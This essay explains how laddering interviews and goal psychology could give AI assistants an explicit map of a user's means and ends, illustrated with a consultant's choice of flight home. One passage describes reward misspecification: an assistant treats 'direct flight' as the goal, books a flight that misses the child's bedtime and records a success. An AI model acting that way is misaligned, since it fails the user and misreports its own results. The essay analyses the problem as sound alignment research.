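# Means-end value hierarchies as an explicit preference model for AI assistants

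## What is a means-end hierarchy, and why might an assistant need one?

A means-end hierarchy is a map of what a person wants and why. It links each want to the further want it serves, ending with things the person wants for their own sake. Market researchers have drawn such maps since the 1980s to explain why people buy one product over another. An AI assistant that books travel or plans meals could keep one for each user and consult it before acting. Assistants today mostly use records of past choices, lists of stated preferences, or scoring functions that developers have fitted to people's ratings instead.

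### The flight home

A consultant travels to clients most weeks and always books a direct flight home, for two reasons. A direct flight usually lands early enough for the consultant to be home before a young child's bedtime, and being there at bedtime is part of family life. It also removes the risk of a missed connection, which could leave the consultant stuck overnight and unable to make the next morning's meeting, and the consultant cares about being reliable at work.

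Today the timetable is unusual. The direct flight lands after bedtime, and a flight with one stop lands before it.

On an ordinary day, the consultant's reasons look like this:

```
     family life              being reliable at work
          ^                             ^
          |                             |
 home before bedtime          no missed connections
          ^                             ^
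          |                             |
          +------- direct flight -------+
```

Each phrase in the diagram is a node, which stands for one thing the consultant wants. Each arrow is a link, which means that the consultant wants the first node because they expect it to bring about the second. A means is any node with an arrow leading out of it, and an end is a node with none. "Home before bedtime" is therefore a means, although it sits above the flight. If another parent gave no further reason for wanting to be home by then, the same node would be an end in that parent's graph.

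The links represent beliefs about the world, which can become false while the wants above them stay the same. Today, the direct flight has lost its link to bedtime but kept its link to missed connections, and the one-stop flight, which the consultant never books, has gained a link to bedtime. The graph shows that the two ends now favour different flights, but choosing between them also depends on how much each end matters and how likely the connection is to fail.

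One means can serve several ends because an action has several consequences and a person may care about more than one of them. *Methodological considerations on the means-end chain analysis revisited* (Kilwinger and van Dam, 2021) reports interviews with 31 Ugandan banana farmers about where they get planting material. When a farmer gave more than one reason for a preference, the interviewers followed up on each reason, and the chain forked. Several means can also serve one end. An earlier meeting would get the consultant home by bedtime as well as any flight would, but an assistant that has recorded only "direct flight" cannot find that substitute.

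### Choices, requests and reasons

A preference model is whatever an assistant uses to predict or score what a user would want. A means-end hierarchy could be one, but the more familiar kind comes from latent preference learning, in which developers collect people's choices or ratings and adjust a model's numerical parameters until it reproduces them. The parameters then encode the preferences without stated reasons. If the result is a function that scores each response or action, and developers use the scores to train or steer an assistant, it is called a reward model.

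Whatever form the model takes, an assistant could store what the consultant chose, what they asked for, and why.

A log of choices is the easiest to collect, because the user does nothing extra, but many explanations fit it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while her assistant watches. If she simply prefers vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. The consultant's log is ambiguous in the same way, because a traveller who just hates changing planes would leave an identical log and would want the direct flight today.

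Language models tend to resolve this kind of ambiguity in favour of the surface feature. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who explain treatment options at length, all of whom happen to be family doctors. The researchers showed nine models 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user in which a value, such as avoiding harm, always appeared together with a superficial trait, such as formal language. They then asked the models to predict the user's choice between options that separated the two. Predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Telling the models to go by the value helped somewhat but left them below chance. Because the earlier choices fit both readings equally well, the 30% figure measures which reading the models favoured, not how often they were wrong. The models were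 also reading examples in a prompt, which is different from fitting a reward model. An assistant that favoured surface features in this way would learn from the consultant's log that the consultant prefers "direct", but miss the reason, "home by bedtime".

If the consultant has said "always book me direct flights home", that request has more authority than a log, and the assistant can follow it to the letter. But people word instructions for ordinary days and forget to withdraw them. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023) describes a user, John, who gives a support agent his ideal exercise schedule and later stops following it. An agent that keeps sending reminders from the old schedule is following his instructions but no longer helping him. The paper cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things an AI system might align with: a person's instructions, intentions,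 revealed preferences, interests or values. The consultant's instruction and intention lead to the same booking for most of the year, but today they may lead to different ones.

If the assistant also knows the consultant's reasons, it can detect that the direct flight now serves only one of its two purposes. It can then ask the consultant whether being home by bedtime is worth the risk of a missed connection tonight. But someone has to supply those reasons, and people don't always report their own reasons accurately.

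Deployed assistants already store some of this. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory as learning a user's "preferences, projects, and constraints", and The Decoder reports that users can read and correct a summary of it, sorted under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. Some entries go beyond facts and tastes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of an entry about a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. But a summary sorted by topic has no place for the links between means and ends. "Prefers direct flights" might be listed under travel and "has a young child" under another heading, with nothing to connect them.

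Some researchers have had the assistant infer a general preference from scattered choices. In *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*, Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026) take a user who books a cheap restaurant, visits a free attraction and rents a compact car, and ask whether an assistant will pick economy class on the user's first flight booking. They use "latent preference" differently from the sense above, to mean a preference that the user never states but the system writes down in words. Their method keeps a written hypothesis about the user and checks it against the whole history before saving it. On the hardest cases, where the missing detail had never come up and the current conversation gave no clue, it raised GPT-5's score from about 21 to about 40 out of 100.

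That abstraction is useful, but "favours low cost" still describes what someone prefers without explaining why. Someone saving for a house and someone bound by an employer's travel policy would get the same entry, but only the second would drop the habit on changing jobs. Writing preferences in words does not fix this by itself. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that unstructured text, like utility functions and preference orderings, makes it hard to distinguish values from other signals.

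### Three criteria

To judge whether the extra structure is worth having for an assistant, we can compare the hierarchy with learned models on three criteria, each with a test question about the flight.

**Inspectability** is how well a person can see what the model holds about a user and how this affects the assistant's behaviour. The second half of the definition matters as much as the first, since a tidy page of entries is little use if the assistant ignores them when it books. *Can the consultant find out, before the assistant pays for the ticket, why it is about to choose the direct flight?*

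**Revision** means changing the model after the user's circumstances or values change, or after someone finds an error. Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, in *Defining an Adaptable Framework for Behaviour Support Agents in Default Logic*, design for this from the start: because users' requirements change over long use, they represent the agent's knowledge and beliefs explicitly, so that one can update them directly. *When the child starts going to bed an hour later, what does someone have to change to get the right bookings, and does anything else change by accident?*

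**Robustness to reward misspecification** concerns the case where the model is wrong. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the objective an assistant pursues and what the user wants. An assistant that takes directness to be the thing the consultant is after would book the late flight tonight and record a success. Marklund and colleagues study exactly this error, the treatment of a means as an end, and prove that in a small model world even a slight dose of it can lead to the worst possible result. A hierarchy can be wrong too, through a missing reason or a false link. *If the model has the consultant's reasons wrong, how bad do the bookings get before anyone notices?*

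### Where the idea comes from

The oldest of the three sources is consumer research. Means-end chain theory sorts a buyer's reasons into three levels: attributes of the product, consequences for the person, and the values those consequences serve. In the flight example, "direct" is an attribute, "home before bedtime" a consequence and "family life" a value. In laddering, the theory's interview method, the interviewer starts from a stated preference and repeatedly asks why it is important. Market researchers then pool many people's answers into one diagram, but an assistant would need a graph for a single user. Researchers have since used the method in tourism, agriculture and user-experience studies, although Kilwinger and van Dam warn that it lacks a clear theoretical foundation and a standard way to analyse the data.

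Psychologists who study goals arrived at a similar structure. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) draws on their work to argue that people have preferences about actions and separate preferences about the goals those actions serve. The psychologist Robert Emmons contributed the idea of a personal striving, which is a goal, such as being a dependable friend, that a person pursues across many situations. Strivings are natural candidates for the top of an assistant's graph.

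The nearest technical precedent comes from user modelling, which builds representations of users for software to act on. In *What should I do?*, Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2018) link a person's actions to values by numbers that change with the situation. Their example is a man with a bad back, whose support agent discourages him from carrying things he does not need. Taking an umbrella counts as −1 for his health, but rain adds 3, bringing the total to +2, so on a wet day the agent should advise him to take it. Today's timetable affects the direct flight in the same way. However, their framework links actions directly to values, with no chain of reasons in between, and leaves out how much the person cares about one value compared with another.

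### Has anyone built one?

As of December 2026, no published assistant appears to use a full laddered hierarchy as its reward model, though this is based on a limited search of the literature. The search found the parts of such a system in separate publications.

Tempo, a research system from Stanford, comes closest. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes how it infers people's long-term goals from screenshots of their everyday computer use. A language model groups what it finds in the screenshots into actions, actions into activities, and activities into strivings, and the user can correct the result. One action can contribute to several activities, and one activity to several strivings, as in the flight graph.

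The Stanford team also built a prototype assistant on top of it. When the first author browsed a family health-monitoring service late one night, a version without the hierarchy suggested comparing products or bookmarking the page. The version with the hierarchy connected the browsing to a striving about family ties, found that this competed with a deadline, and suggested setting aside 30 minutes before the next assignment to finish the evaluation and update the author's parents. This is a single demonstration on one of the system's makers. Tempo also gets its reasons from screenshots, a questionnaire and users' edits, without laddering, and the team uses the hierarchy to inform suggestions and coaching, not as a reward model.

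Other systems score behaviour using readable goals or reasons, but don't arrange them in a hierarchy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines an assistant's reward as the number of the user's current goals that it satisfies. A shopper's goals might be "vanilla cake for 12" and "no dairy". The set doesn't link each goal to the end it serves, so if "no dairy" was for a guest who then cancels, nothing in the set shows that the goal is obsolete. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) have users talk through their judgements with a language model, then give the conversation to a second model that scores new behaviour in the user's place. In two studies with 30 participants in total, this was 9–12% more accurate than a version without the reflective dialogue. The transcript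 contains the user's reasons but doesn't organise them into a hierarchy. *HyperTrace* (2026) likewise keeps written hypotheses about a user's immediate intent and lasting preferences, and adjusts them in response to feedback without retraining the model.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes an explicit graph of values, called a "moral graph", as a target for AI alignment. The graph is built from many people's answers, and each arrow runs from one value to another that participants consider wiser in the same context. The arrows therefore cannot show what end a choice serves, such as why a traveler wants a direct flight.

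Laddering interviews are already partly automated. In *LadderTeam* (2026), one language model conducts the interview while a second evaluates each question and answer in the background. The system is for software designers who need to know what a tester means by a comment like "Something feels off".

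## How does a laddering interview turn a preference into a chain of reasons?

Laddering began in clinical psychology. In 1955 the psychologist George Kelly proposed that people make sense of the world through a limited set of either-or distinctions, such as "close by" or "far away", which Kelly called personal constructs. Kelly held that people arrange these constructs in a hierarchy and choose by preferring one side of a distinction to the other. In a 1965 PhD thesis, Kelly's student Dennis Hinkle developed a way to reach the upper levels of that hierarchy. According to the entry *Laddering* in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, Hinkle also argued that people's most abstract constructs are the hardest to change. The thesis never appeared in print, and the name "laddering" comes from the psychologists Bannister and Mair, who described the method in 1968.

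Jonathan Gutman adapted laddering for consumer research in 1982 (Veludo-de-Oliveira, Ikeda and Campomar, 2006, *Discussing Laddering Application by the Means-End Chain Theory*). His means-end chain theory, which has three levels (attributes, consequences and values), holds that people learn which consequences to expect from a product and that their values are the main influence on what they choose. People accept some unwelcome consequences for the sake of a higher-level value. For example, a student may dislike long hours of study but put up with them for a sense of achievement.

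In Gutman's means-end hierarchy, a lower item has to cause the one above it. Kilwinger and van Dam point out that in Kelly's theory, by contrast, a construct can be higher simply because it is more general, as "potato" is more general than any variety of potato. Placing "direct flights" under "air travel" creates a hierarchy of Kelly's kind, but it doesn't explain why the consultant wants direct flights.

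Later researchers split each of the three levels in two. Attributes can be concrete, like price, or abstract, like style. Consequences can be functional, like ease of use, or psychological, like status. Values can be instrumental (ways of behaving, such as ambition) or terminal (final states, such as prosperity). An instrumental value leads to a terminal one, so in the flight graph it would count as a means. "Being reliable at work" may well be an instrumental value, so a ladder that stops there may not have reached an end.

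### The interview

*Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) describes the full procedure. Most of its examples concern wine coolers, bottled drinks weaker than a cocktail. The interviewer begins by telling the respondent that there are no right or wrong answers, and that some questions may sound obvious or even stupid.

The respondent then has to name some differences between brands to give the interviewer a place to start. One way to get these is to show three brands at a time and ask how two are alike but different from the third. Given a Lincoln Continental, a Mustang and a Cadillac, a person might separate them by manufacturer or by size.

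The interviewer can also ask why someone prefers their favourite brand to their second favourite, or why they rarely buy a brand they like. In a study of snack chips, people explained the gap between what they liked and what they ate by describing how they limited their snacking, which a purchase log would not have shown.

Asking about a particular occasion helps when people name only superficial differences between options. In a study of fast-food restaurants, people who were shown three restaurants at a time gave differences such as hamburgers versus chicken, which didn't lead to deeper reasons. The researchers then asked about occasions from the respondent's own life, such as stopping for lunch on the way home from shopping with young children. An assistant would also need to ask about the occasion, since the consultant's reasons for taking a direct flight home may not apply to the flight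 out.

For each difference, the respondent says which side they prefer, and the preferred side becomes the bottom of a ladder. Preferring one side does not mean that more of it is always better. The banana farmers in Kilwinger and van Dam's study described a large-scale farmer as far away compared with a neighbour but close by compared with a nursery. The distance a person likes best may lie in between.

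People can usually name only 10 to 12 differences between products of the same type. The interviewer chooses which to pursue, either by judgement or by asking the respondent to rate how important each one is. An assistant that serves one person has good reason to use the ratings, because it has no wider research question to answer.

The interviewer then begins asking "Why is that important to you?" One of Reynolds and Gutman's respondents liked a wine cooler after work for its full-bodied taste. The first two answers got no further than that it was satisfying and enjoyable. The interviewer then asked what the respondent would drink if there were no coolers. It would probably be a light beer, the respondent replied, but beer was hard to stop drinking, whereas coolers were filling. Drinking on into the evening meant falling asleep early and missing the chance to talk to his wife once the children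 were in bed. Reynolds and Gutman summarise the conversation as a ladder, which runs from bottom to top:

```
good family life                   (value)
       ^
able to talk to my wife            (consequence)
       ^
don't fall asleep                  (consequence)
       ^
consume less alcohol               (consequence)
       ^
filled up, easy to stop            (attribute)
       ^
full-bodied taste, less alcohol    (attribute)
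```

The ladder is tidier than the conversation. The respondent never mentioned the drink's alcohol content, and brought up how filling it was only to compare it with beer, not to explain why the taste mattered. An assistant that kept only the ladder would record a link from taste to fullness that the respondent did not quite make.

People get stuck in these interviews because they have never thought about the reason, or because the questions have become too personal. Reynolds and Gutman recommend several ways to get them moving again, each with an example:

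| What the interviewer does | What the respondent says | Value reached |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about a particular occasion | Cannot say why less alcohol matters, then recalls a long party last weekend and not wanting to get drunk | Belonging |
| Asks what they would do without the product | Would drink beer after work, and fall asleep early | Family life |
| Asks why they avoid the alternative (negative laddering) | Buys small bottles out of habit, but adds that a large one gets warm and the rest goes to waste | Responsibility to family |
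| Asks what has changed over time | Drank beer at college, and now wants to look sophisticated among coworkers | Belonging |
| Asks about other people | Drinks coolers at friends' parties because they are there, and guesses that the friends want to impress | Self-esteem |
| Stays silent | Sees no benefit in carbonation, then calls it refreshing and the drink a reward after mowing the lawn | Accomplishment |

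The question about other people is the riskiest of these for an assistant. The self-esteem in that ladder is the respondent's guess about the friends' motive, but Reynolds and Gutman record it like any other ladder. An assistant that did the same would attribute someone else's motive to its user.

For sensitive subjects, they also suggest moving on and coming back later. Another option, which they consider more dangerous, is for the interviewer to confide a personal fact, usually a made-up one. An assistant can easily come back to a subject later, but it could not make up a personal fact without deceiving its user.

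Reynolds and Gutman estimate from experience that a typical interview takes 60 to 75 minutes, and that roughly three quarters of respondents produce two or three ladders while the rest produce no more than one. The number of ladders also depends on the subject. Kilwinger and van Dam's farmers averaged 16 each, perhaps because farmers buying planting material are experts investing in their own business. However, differences in method make the two figures hard to compare.

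An hour is a lot to ask of a user for two or three ladders about one kind of purchase. An assistant that covered travel, meals and work this way would need many hours, unless software could collect the reasons as it went along. The questioning can also become tiresome. Veludo-de-Oliveira and colleagues relay a common criticism that people who are repeatedly asked "why" may start looking for rational arguments to justify themselves.

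### From 67 ladders to one map

After the interviews, a market researcher has many ladders in different people's words. Reynolds and Gutman use invented data to show how to combine them, with one ladder for each of 67 wine-cooler drinkers.

The analyst first sorts everything the respondents said into a list of codes. The wine-cooler data have 23 codes, of which 7 are attributes, 12 are consequences and 4 are values. "Not too drunk", "not too tired" and "don't say dumb things" all go under "avoid negatives of alcohol". If the analyst had coded them separately, each would probably have been too rare to appear on the final map.

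Broad codes can also hide disagreements. Kilwinger and van Dam tried merging "traditional cultivar" and "improved cultivar" into "cultivar type". The merged version showed that farmers cared about the type of banana plant because it affected disease resistance, but no longer showed that they valued traditional plants for their taste and long life, and improved ones for their big bunches.

The analyst next counts how often each code leads to each other code. A link is direct if the two codes are adjacent in a respondent's ladder, and indirect if other codes come between them. One respondent's ladder runs from carbonation to refreshing, thirst-quenching, reward and accomplishment. It contains four direct links, such as carbonation to refreshing, and six indirect ones, such as carbonation to reward.

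The totals go into a table called an implication matrix. This is the part of it that concerns carbonation and belonging, with direct links before the plus sign and indirect links after it:

| From ↓ to → | Refreshing | Thirst-quenching | Reward | Impress others | Belonging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Carbonation** | 10 + 0 | 4 + 6 | 0 + 14 | 0 + 4 | 0 + 0 |
| **Refreshing** | | 10 + 0 | 5 + 10 | 0 + 6 | 0 + 5 |
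| **Thirst-quenching** | | | 14 + 0 | 0 + 8 | 0 + 4 |
| **Reward** | | | | 11 + 0 | 0 + 6 |
| **Impress others** | | | | | 10 + 0 |

To draw the map, the analyst picks a cutoff and ignores any link that occurs less often. Reynolds and Gutman use a cutoff of 4. They start in the carbonation row, where the first link to reach the cutoff goes to refreshing. In the refreshing row, the first such link goes to thirst-quenching, and they continue this way through reward and impressing others to belonging. Then they go back for the branches, such as the one from reward to accomplishment, and repeat the process for the other attributes.

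The result is a hierarchical value map, a diagram of the links that recur across many people's ladders. Drawing it takes some judgement. For example, ten people linked carbonation to thirst-quenching, directly or indirectly, but the map has no separate line between the two because it already connects them through refreshing. The map accounts for 94.5% of all the direct and indirect links in the 67 ladders.

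Yet nobody in the data linked carbonation to belonging, as the top right cell of the table shows. Of the fifteen people who started from carbonation, six ended at accomplishment, four ended at self-esteem, and five stopped before reaching a value. Ten people linked impressing others to belonging, but four of them started from "crisp", five from "expensive" and one from the label. The chain from carbonation to belonging joins the lower part of some people's ladders to the upper part of other people's.

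Reynolds and Gutman reserve the word "ladder" for what an individual says and use "chain" for a path on the map, and they state that a chain need not match anyone's ladder. The 94.5% figure doesn't show that any one person gave the whole carbonation chain, because it counts links between pairs of codes, and every step of that chain is a common pair.

This may be acceptable for an advertiser, since one advertisement has to reach many people. Reynolds and Gutman even treat a weak link as an opportunity. Few respondents connected low alcohol with socialising or belonging, so a campaign might try to strengthen that connection, as Reynolds and Gutman say one brand of low-alcohol beer had done.

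An assistant has to get one person's reasons right. Suppose an airline interviewed its passengers and used the same code, "home before bedtime", for the consultant's answer, which refers to the child's bedtime, and for answers from travellers who mean their own. The map might then contain a chain from direct flights through bedtime to a good night's sleep. An assistant that mistook this chain for the consultant's reasoning might deal with a late arrival by booking a quiet hotel near the airport. The assistant could use the map to choose questions, but it would still have to ask the consultant.

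Another problem is that the cutoff removes whatever is peculiar to one person. Among Kilwinger and van Dam's 31 farmers, 60% of the 420 different direct links were each made by only one farmer. A cutoff of four farmers left 51 links, or about 12%, so the map omitted most of what distinguished one farmer from another. Reynolds and Gutman had suggested that a cutoff of 4 would typically preserve up to two thirds of the relations in a study of 50 people. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because in the 12% figure a link made by one farmer has the same weight as a link made by twenty.

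Even the counting rule affects which values appear on the map. Some programs count every mention of a link, while others count each person once, however often they repeat it. Kilwinger and van Dam drew a map each way, choosing cutoffs that kept about the same share of links. Counting mentions kept 15 of the farmers' 25 values on the map, while counting people kept only 6. *Maize variety traits for different needs*, a 2026 study of Kenyan smallholders, counts people. This suits a researcher who wants to know what a population shares, but it also removes values that matter a great deal to a few people.

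An assistant with a single user can skip the pooling and keep every link. But it then loses a check on errors, because a link made by many people is unlikely to be a slip of the tongue. A reason that one user mentions once could be central to their life or a passing remark, and the assistant would have to ask again or watch what the user does to tell which.

A missing link is even harder to interpret. Kilwinger and van Dam imagine two groups of farmers who both say that using less pesticide saves money, but only one group adds that it is better for their health. The other group may care less about health, or may not know that pesticides can harm it. They may also be organic growers, who never have to consider using pesticides. Likewise, if the consultant had never mentioned missed connections, an assistant could not conclude that the consultant was willing to risk one.

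### Open questions, forms and fixed lists

The interview described so far is soft laddering, in which people talk freely and the interviewer follows up on what they say. It is the most common version. *Means-End Chain Theory* (Borgardt, 2020) reviewed 157 articles published between 2001 and 2018, 52% of which used soft laddering alone. The interview doesn't have to be in person, and researchers have run it by instant messenger since at least 2002.

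Hard laddering replaces the conversation with a form. In a typical version, the respondent names an important attribute, then up to three consequences of it, then up to three reasons why each consequence matters. This costs less and allows larger samples, and 19% of the articles in Borgardt's review used it alone. Another 16% combined the two methods. But there is no interviewer to notice a vague answer or wait in silence until the respondent thinks of a better one.

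RTB's *User guide to means-end chain analysis*, written for agricultural researchers, recommends about 40 interviews for a soft laddering study. It says that hard laddering can handle more people but captures fewer of the farmers' own categories. In soft laddering, farmers answer freely and may raise motives that the researchers had not imagined. This is a strong argument for an assistant to ask open questions, since an airline's list of reasons to fly direct is unlikely to include "home before bedtime".

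Russell, Busson and colleagues (2004), in *A comparison of three laddering techniques*, compared soft laddering interviews with paper and computer forms. They asked 140 mothers how they chose breakfast for their children. Of these, 49 gave interviews, 46 filled in the paper form and 45 used the computer. When the researchers left values out of the count, the computer form produced the most ladders, followed by the paper form and then the interviews. The interviews produced more links between levels than the forms did. Similar ideas came up in all three groups.

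The researchers attributed the difference to memory, because the interviewed mothers had to recall their reasons, while those using the forms could recognise them. They also found the map from the interviews hard to read, and questioned whether soft laddering suits a study that needs a brief account of a complicated choice. That criticism matters less for an assistant, which does not have to fit 49 people's reasons into one diagram. An assistant may need the extra links, but they are not necessarily the right ones.

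The association pattern technique restricts the respondent further. The researcher lists the attributes, consequences and values in advance and arranges them in two grids. The respondent marks which attributes lead to which consequences in one grid, and which consequences lead to which values in the other. Respondents don't have to put their reasons into words, but they also can't add a reason that the researcher left out.

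The lists often come from open questions. For *Consumer Perception of Karoo Lamb as a Product of Origin*, Weissnar and du Rand ran three focus groups of seven people each to find out what South Africans look for in lamb from the Karoo, a dry region known for its meat. They then surveyed 276 people by email. Those who preferred Karoo lamb most often took price as a sign of quality, while those with no preference about origin most often linked it to value for money. Higher up the ladder, the groups barely differed, and in both the most common value attached to a quality product was feeling safe. People who want the same things can buy differently because they hold different beliefs about the product, and an assistant given only their values could not tell them apart.

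*An Investigation into the Association Pattern Technique* (Ter Hofstede et al., 1998) compared the grids with laddering. The two methods produced different content, which the researchers attributed to the different tasks. They could not reject the hypothesis that the networks from the two methods had the same structure, but this doesn't show that the structures were the same. So the grids may be a reasonable way to study how a population's reasons are connected, but they can't be assumed to recover the reasons a person would give unprompted.

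The technique also assumes that the link from a consequence to a value doesn't depend on which attribute led to the consequence. For example, a respondent might mark that a high price indicates quality and, separately, that quality makes them feel safe. The researcher joins these into a chain from price to safety, although the respondent never considered the whole chain. The chain is valid only if quality makes the respondent feel safe whichever attribute indicates it. Ter Hofstede and colleagues tested the assumption on data about four products and found consistent support for it.

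The flight graph relies on a similar assumption, which could easily fail for one person even if it holds across a sample of shoppers. Saving money might serve the consultant's family life when the consultant pays for the ticket, but serve being reliable at work when the client pays. A graph with a single "saves money" node would connect a cheap ticket on the client's account to family life, even though the client's saving doesn't benefit the consultant's family. In an interview, the consultant could explain the difference and the assistant could split the node in two, whereas a grid with "saves money" printed on it gives the consultant no way to explain.

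## What does the psychology of goals say about how wants are organised?

A ladder captures the reasons someone gives on the day of the interview. It leaves out how close they are to getting what they want, what they would do if their usual way of getting it failed, and which of their wants conflict. Psychologists who study goals have theories about all three.

### Each level sets a standard for the next

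Control theory treats behaviour somewhat like a thermostat. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a standard, the temperature someone has chosen, and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. William Powers argued that all behaviour works this way, whether a person is keeping warm, looking after a relationship or building a career. As *To Mix or Not To Mix?* explains, Powers also held that people's standards come from inside them, whereas someone else sets a thermostat's standard. In *Control theory*, Carver and Scheier (1982) applied the idea to personality, social, clinical and health psychology.

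The basic unit is a feedback loop. A person perceives how things are, compares this with a standard, and acts if there is a gap. *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders* points out that the action works indirectly, by changing the person's surroundings and therefore what the person perceives. The comparison then starts again.

Higher goals control lower ones by setting their standards. *The Take Control Course*, which explains the reasoning behind a group therapy based on Powers's work, gives the example of someone who wants to be successful. That goal leads to the lower goal of meeting deadlines at work, which leads to staying late on an important project, which sets goals for the movements of the body. Carver and Scheier proposed nine levels of goals. *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age* uses only three for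 health habits: improving one's health, walking 10,000 steps a day, and taking a particular walk.

One of the consultant's goals might work its way down like this:

| Level | Standard | What the consultant notices | What the consultant decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family life | Be there for most bedtimes | Missed two this week | Be home before bedtime tonight |
| Tonight's journey | Be home before bedtime tonight | The last flight that lands in time leaves at 5:30 | Leave the client's office by 4:00 |
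| The meeting | Leave the client's office by 4:00 | At 3:30, two items remain | Suggest discussing the last item by phone |

Each decision becomes the standard in the row below. Read from the bottom up, the decisions form an ordinary ladder, in which the consultant suggests a phone call in order to leave by 4:00, and wants to leave by 4:00 in order to be home before bedtime. A ladder leaves out what the consultant notices.

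In control theory, the gap between a person's goal and their current state affects how hard they try. *Using Feedback to Promote Physical Activity* sets out what the theory predicts for exercise: people who learn that they have fallen short of their goal should do more, and those who learn that they have passed it should carry on as before or ease off. A consultant who has missed two bedtimes might therefore accept a risky connection tonight, while one who has made every bedtime this week might prefer the safer, later flight. Both would give the same ladder of reasons, so an assistant would have to keep track of recent bedtimes as well as why the consultant cares about them. Even then the prediction could be wrong, since a parent who has made every bedtime might be especially keen not to break the run.

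The same paper reports that exercise programmes based on control theory have worked better than others. This is a good reason to set targets and compare progress against them, but it is weak evidence that people's goals form nine levels of feedback loops. The loop also depends on what the person perceives, and *Self-directed coaching* warns that people who misjudge their current state will work towards the wrong target. An assistant with access to the consultant's calendar could at least count missed bedtimes correctly.

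When a person keeps falling short of a standard, they can try another way of meeting it or change the standard itself. In control theory, the first is a change at a lower level and the second a change at a higher one. *A Meta-Analytic Review and Conceptual Model of Goal Adjustment* draws on 235 studies of how people adjust their goals in response to difficulties. The two kinds of change can look the same to an observer. If the consultant gets home late every night for a month, bedtime may have become less important, or the client may have started holding later meetings. The assistant should ask which has changed before it edits the graph.

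### How people describe what they are doing

Any act can be correctly described in several ways. Booking a flight, for example, can also be described as typing in a card number or as getting home to the family. Action identification theory sorts these descriptions by level. A low-level description specifies how a person performs the act, and a high-level one gives the reason for it or its effect (Vallacher and Wegner, *Levels of Personal Agency*, 1989). According to Vallacher, Wegner and Somoza (1989), people are naturally inclined towards the meaningful, high-level description, but concern about performing well often leads them to use a lower-level one.

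Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1984), in *The Emergence of Action*, made an easy act difficult by having people drink coffee from an awkward, heavy cup. These people were more likely than those with an ordinary cup to choose descriptions such as lifting a cup to their lips, and less likely to choose ones such as getting energised. They were also more willing to accept a suggestion about what their coffee drinking meant, and to act on it afterwards. The researchers suggested that people thinking only about the details of an act have no larger account of it in mind, so they accept one that someone offers.

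This affects when an assistant should ask why. If the consultant is standing at a closed gate, trying to get onto another flight, and the assistant asks why the next flight matters, they will probably talk about seats and departure times. A leading question such as "Is this about tomorrow's meeting?" would be worse, because the consultant might agree and the assistant would record a reason that it had supplied itself.

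Unfortunately, the assistant most needs to know the user's reasons when a plan has failed, because it has to find a substitute. It would do better to collect them beforehand, for instance after a routine booking, and to offer only a concrete choice between two flights when the traveller is stuck at the gate. This advice goes beyond the experiment, which studied an act people had just performed and did not compare laddering interviews held at different times.

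People also differ in the level at which they habitually describe their actions. Vallacher and Wegner measured this with the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that offers two descriptions of each everyday act. "Making a list", for example, can be "writing things down" or "getting organized". A user who tends to choose the more concrete description may produce short ladders about everything. An assistant should not conclude that this user has fewer ends than a more talkative one. It might learn more by asking what would go wrong without the direct flight than by repeating "why?".

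### Several means to one end, several ends for one means

Arie Kruglanski and colleagues developed goal systems theory, which describes goals and means as a network of associations in memory. They use "equifinality" for several means to one goal and "multifinality" for one means to several goals. The flight graph has examples of both.

Equifinality, where several means serve the same end, makes substitution possible, but a substitute that serves one end may be useless for another. If the assistant moved the meeting forward and then booked a cheaper flight with one stop, the consultant would arrive in time for bedtime but would again risk a missed connection. Before replacing a means, the assistant has to check every end it serves.

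Having alternatives in mind can also weaken a person's attachment to what they are already doing. *Comparison of Two Theory-Based, Fully Automated Telephone Interventions*, the plan for a trial on healthy eating, borrows goal systems theory's prediction that people are less likely to keep up a goal if another seems to serve the same purpose. Someone who exercises for their health may exercise less if they think a good diet is enough. *Diluting Identity* tested a related idea and found, in two studies, that people identified less strongly with any particular social group when they had several in mind that served the same goal. By the same logic, an assistant that kept suggesting other ways to spend time with the child might make bedtime seem less important to the consultant.

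When a means serves several ends (multifinality), people tend to see it as less effective for any one of them. *Counterfinality* (Schumpe, Bélanger and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this "dilution effect" with a mouthwash that prevents cavities and whitens teeth. It seems worse at whitening than a mouthwash that only whitens, even if the two work equally well.

The proposed explanation comes from research on memory, where an item with more connections has a weaker link to each. Suppose a means has a total strength of 1 to divide among its goals. A single goal gets all of it, while two goals might get 0.5 each. Schumpe and colleagues reasoned that if a means harms one goal, its link to the goal it serves should become stronger. If the harmful link counts as −0.3, the other can rise to 1.3 without changing the total. They call such a means counterfinal and predict that it will seem unusually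 effective. An earlier experiment by Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski is consistent with this prediction. People listed things they could accomplish at the library, and those who also had to list two goals they could not accomplish there rated going to the library as more useful than the others did.

Schumpe and colleagues ran five studies, beginning with a survey of 96 Americans who had tattoos. Each gave a main reason for getting one, such as showing off or rebelling against their parents. They then rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed that it had been painful, and how effective it had been for that purpose. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.42, so pain accounted for about 18% of the variation in effectiveness. But this could simply be because large tattoos hurt more and are also better for showing off, or because some people give high ratings to everything.

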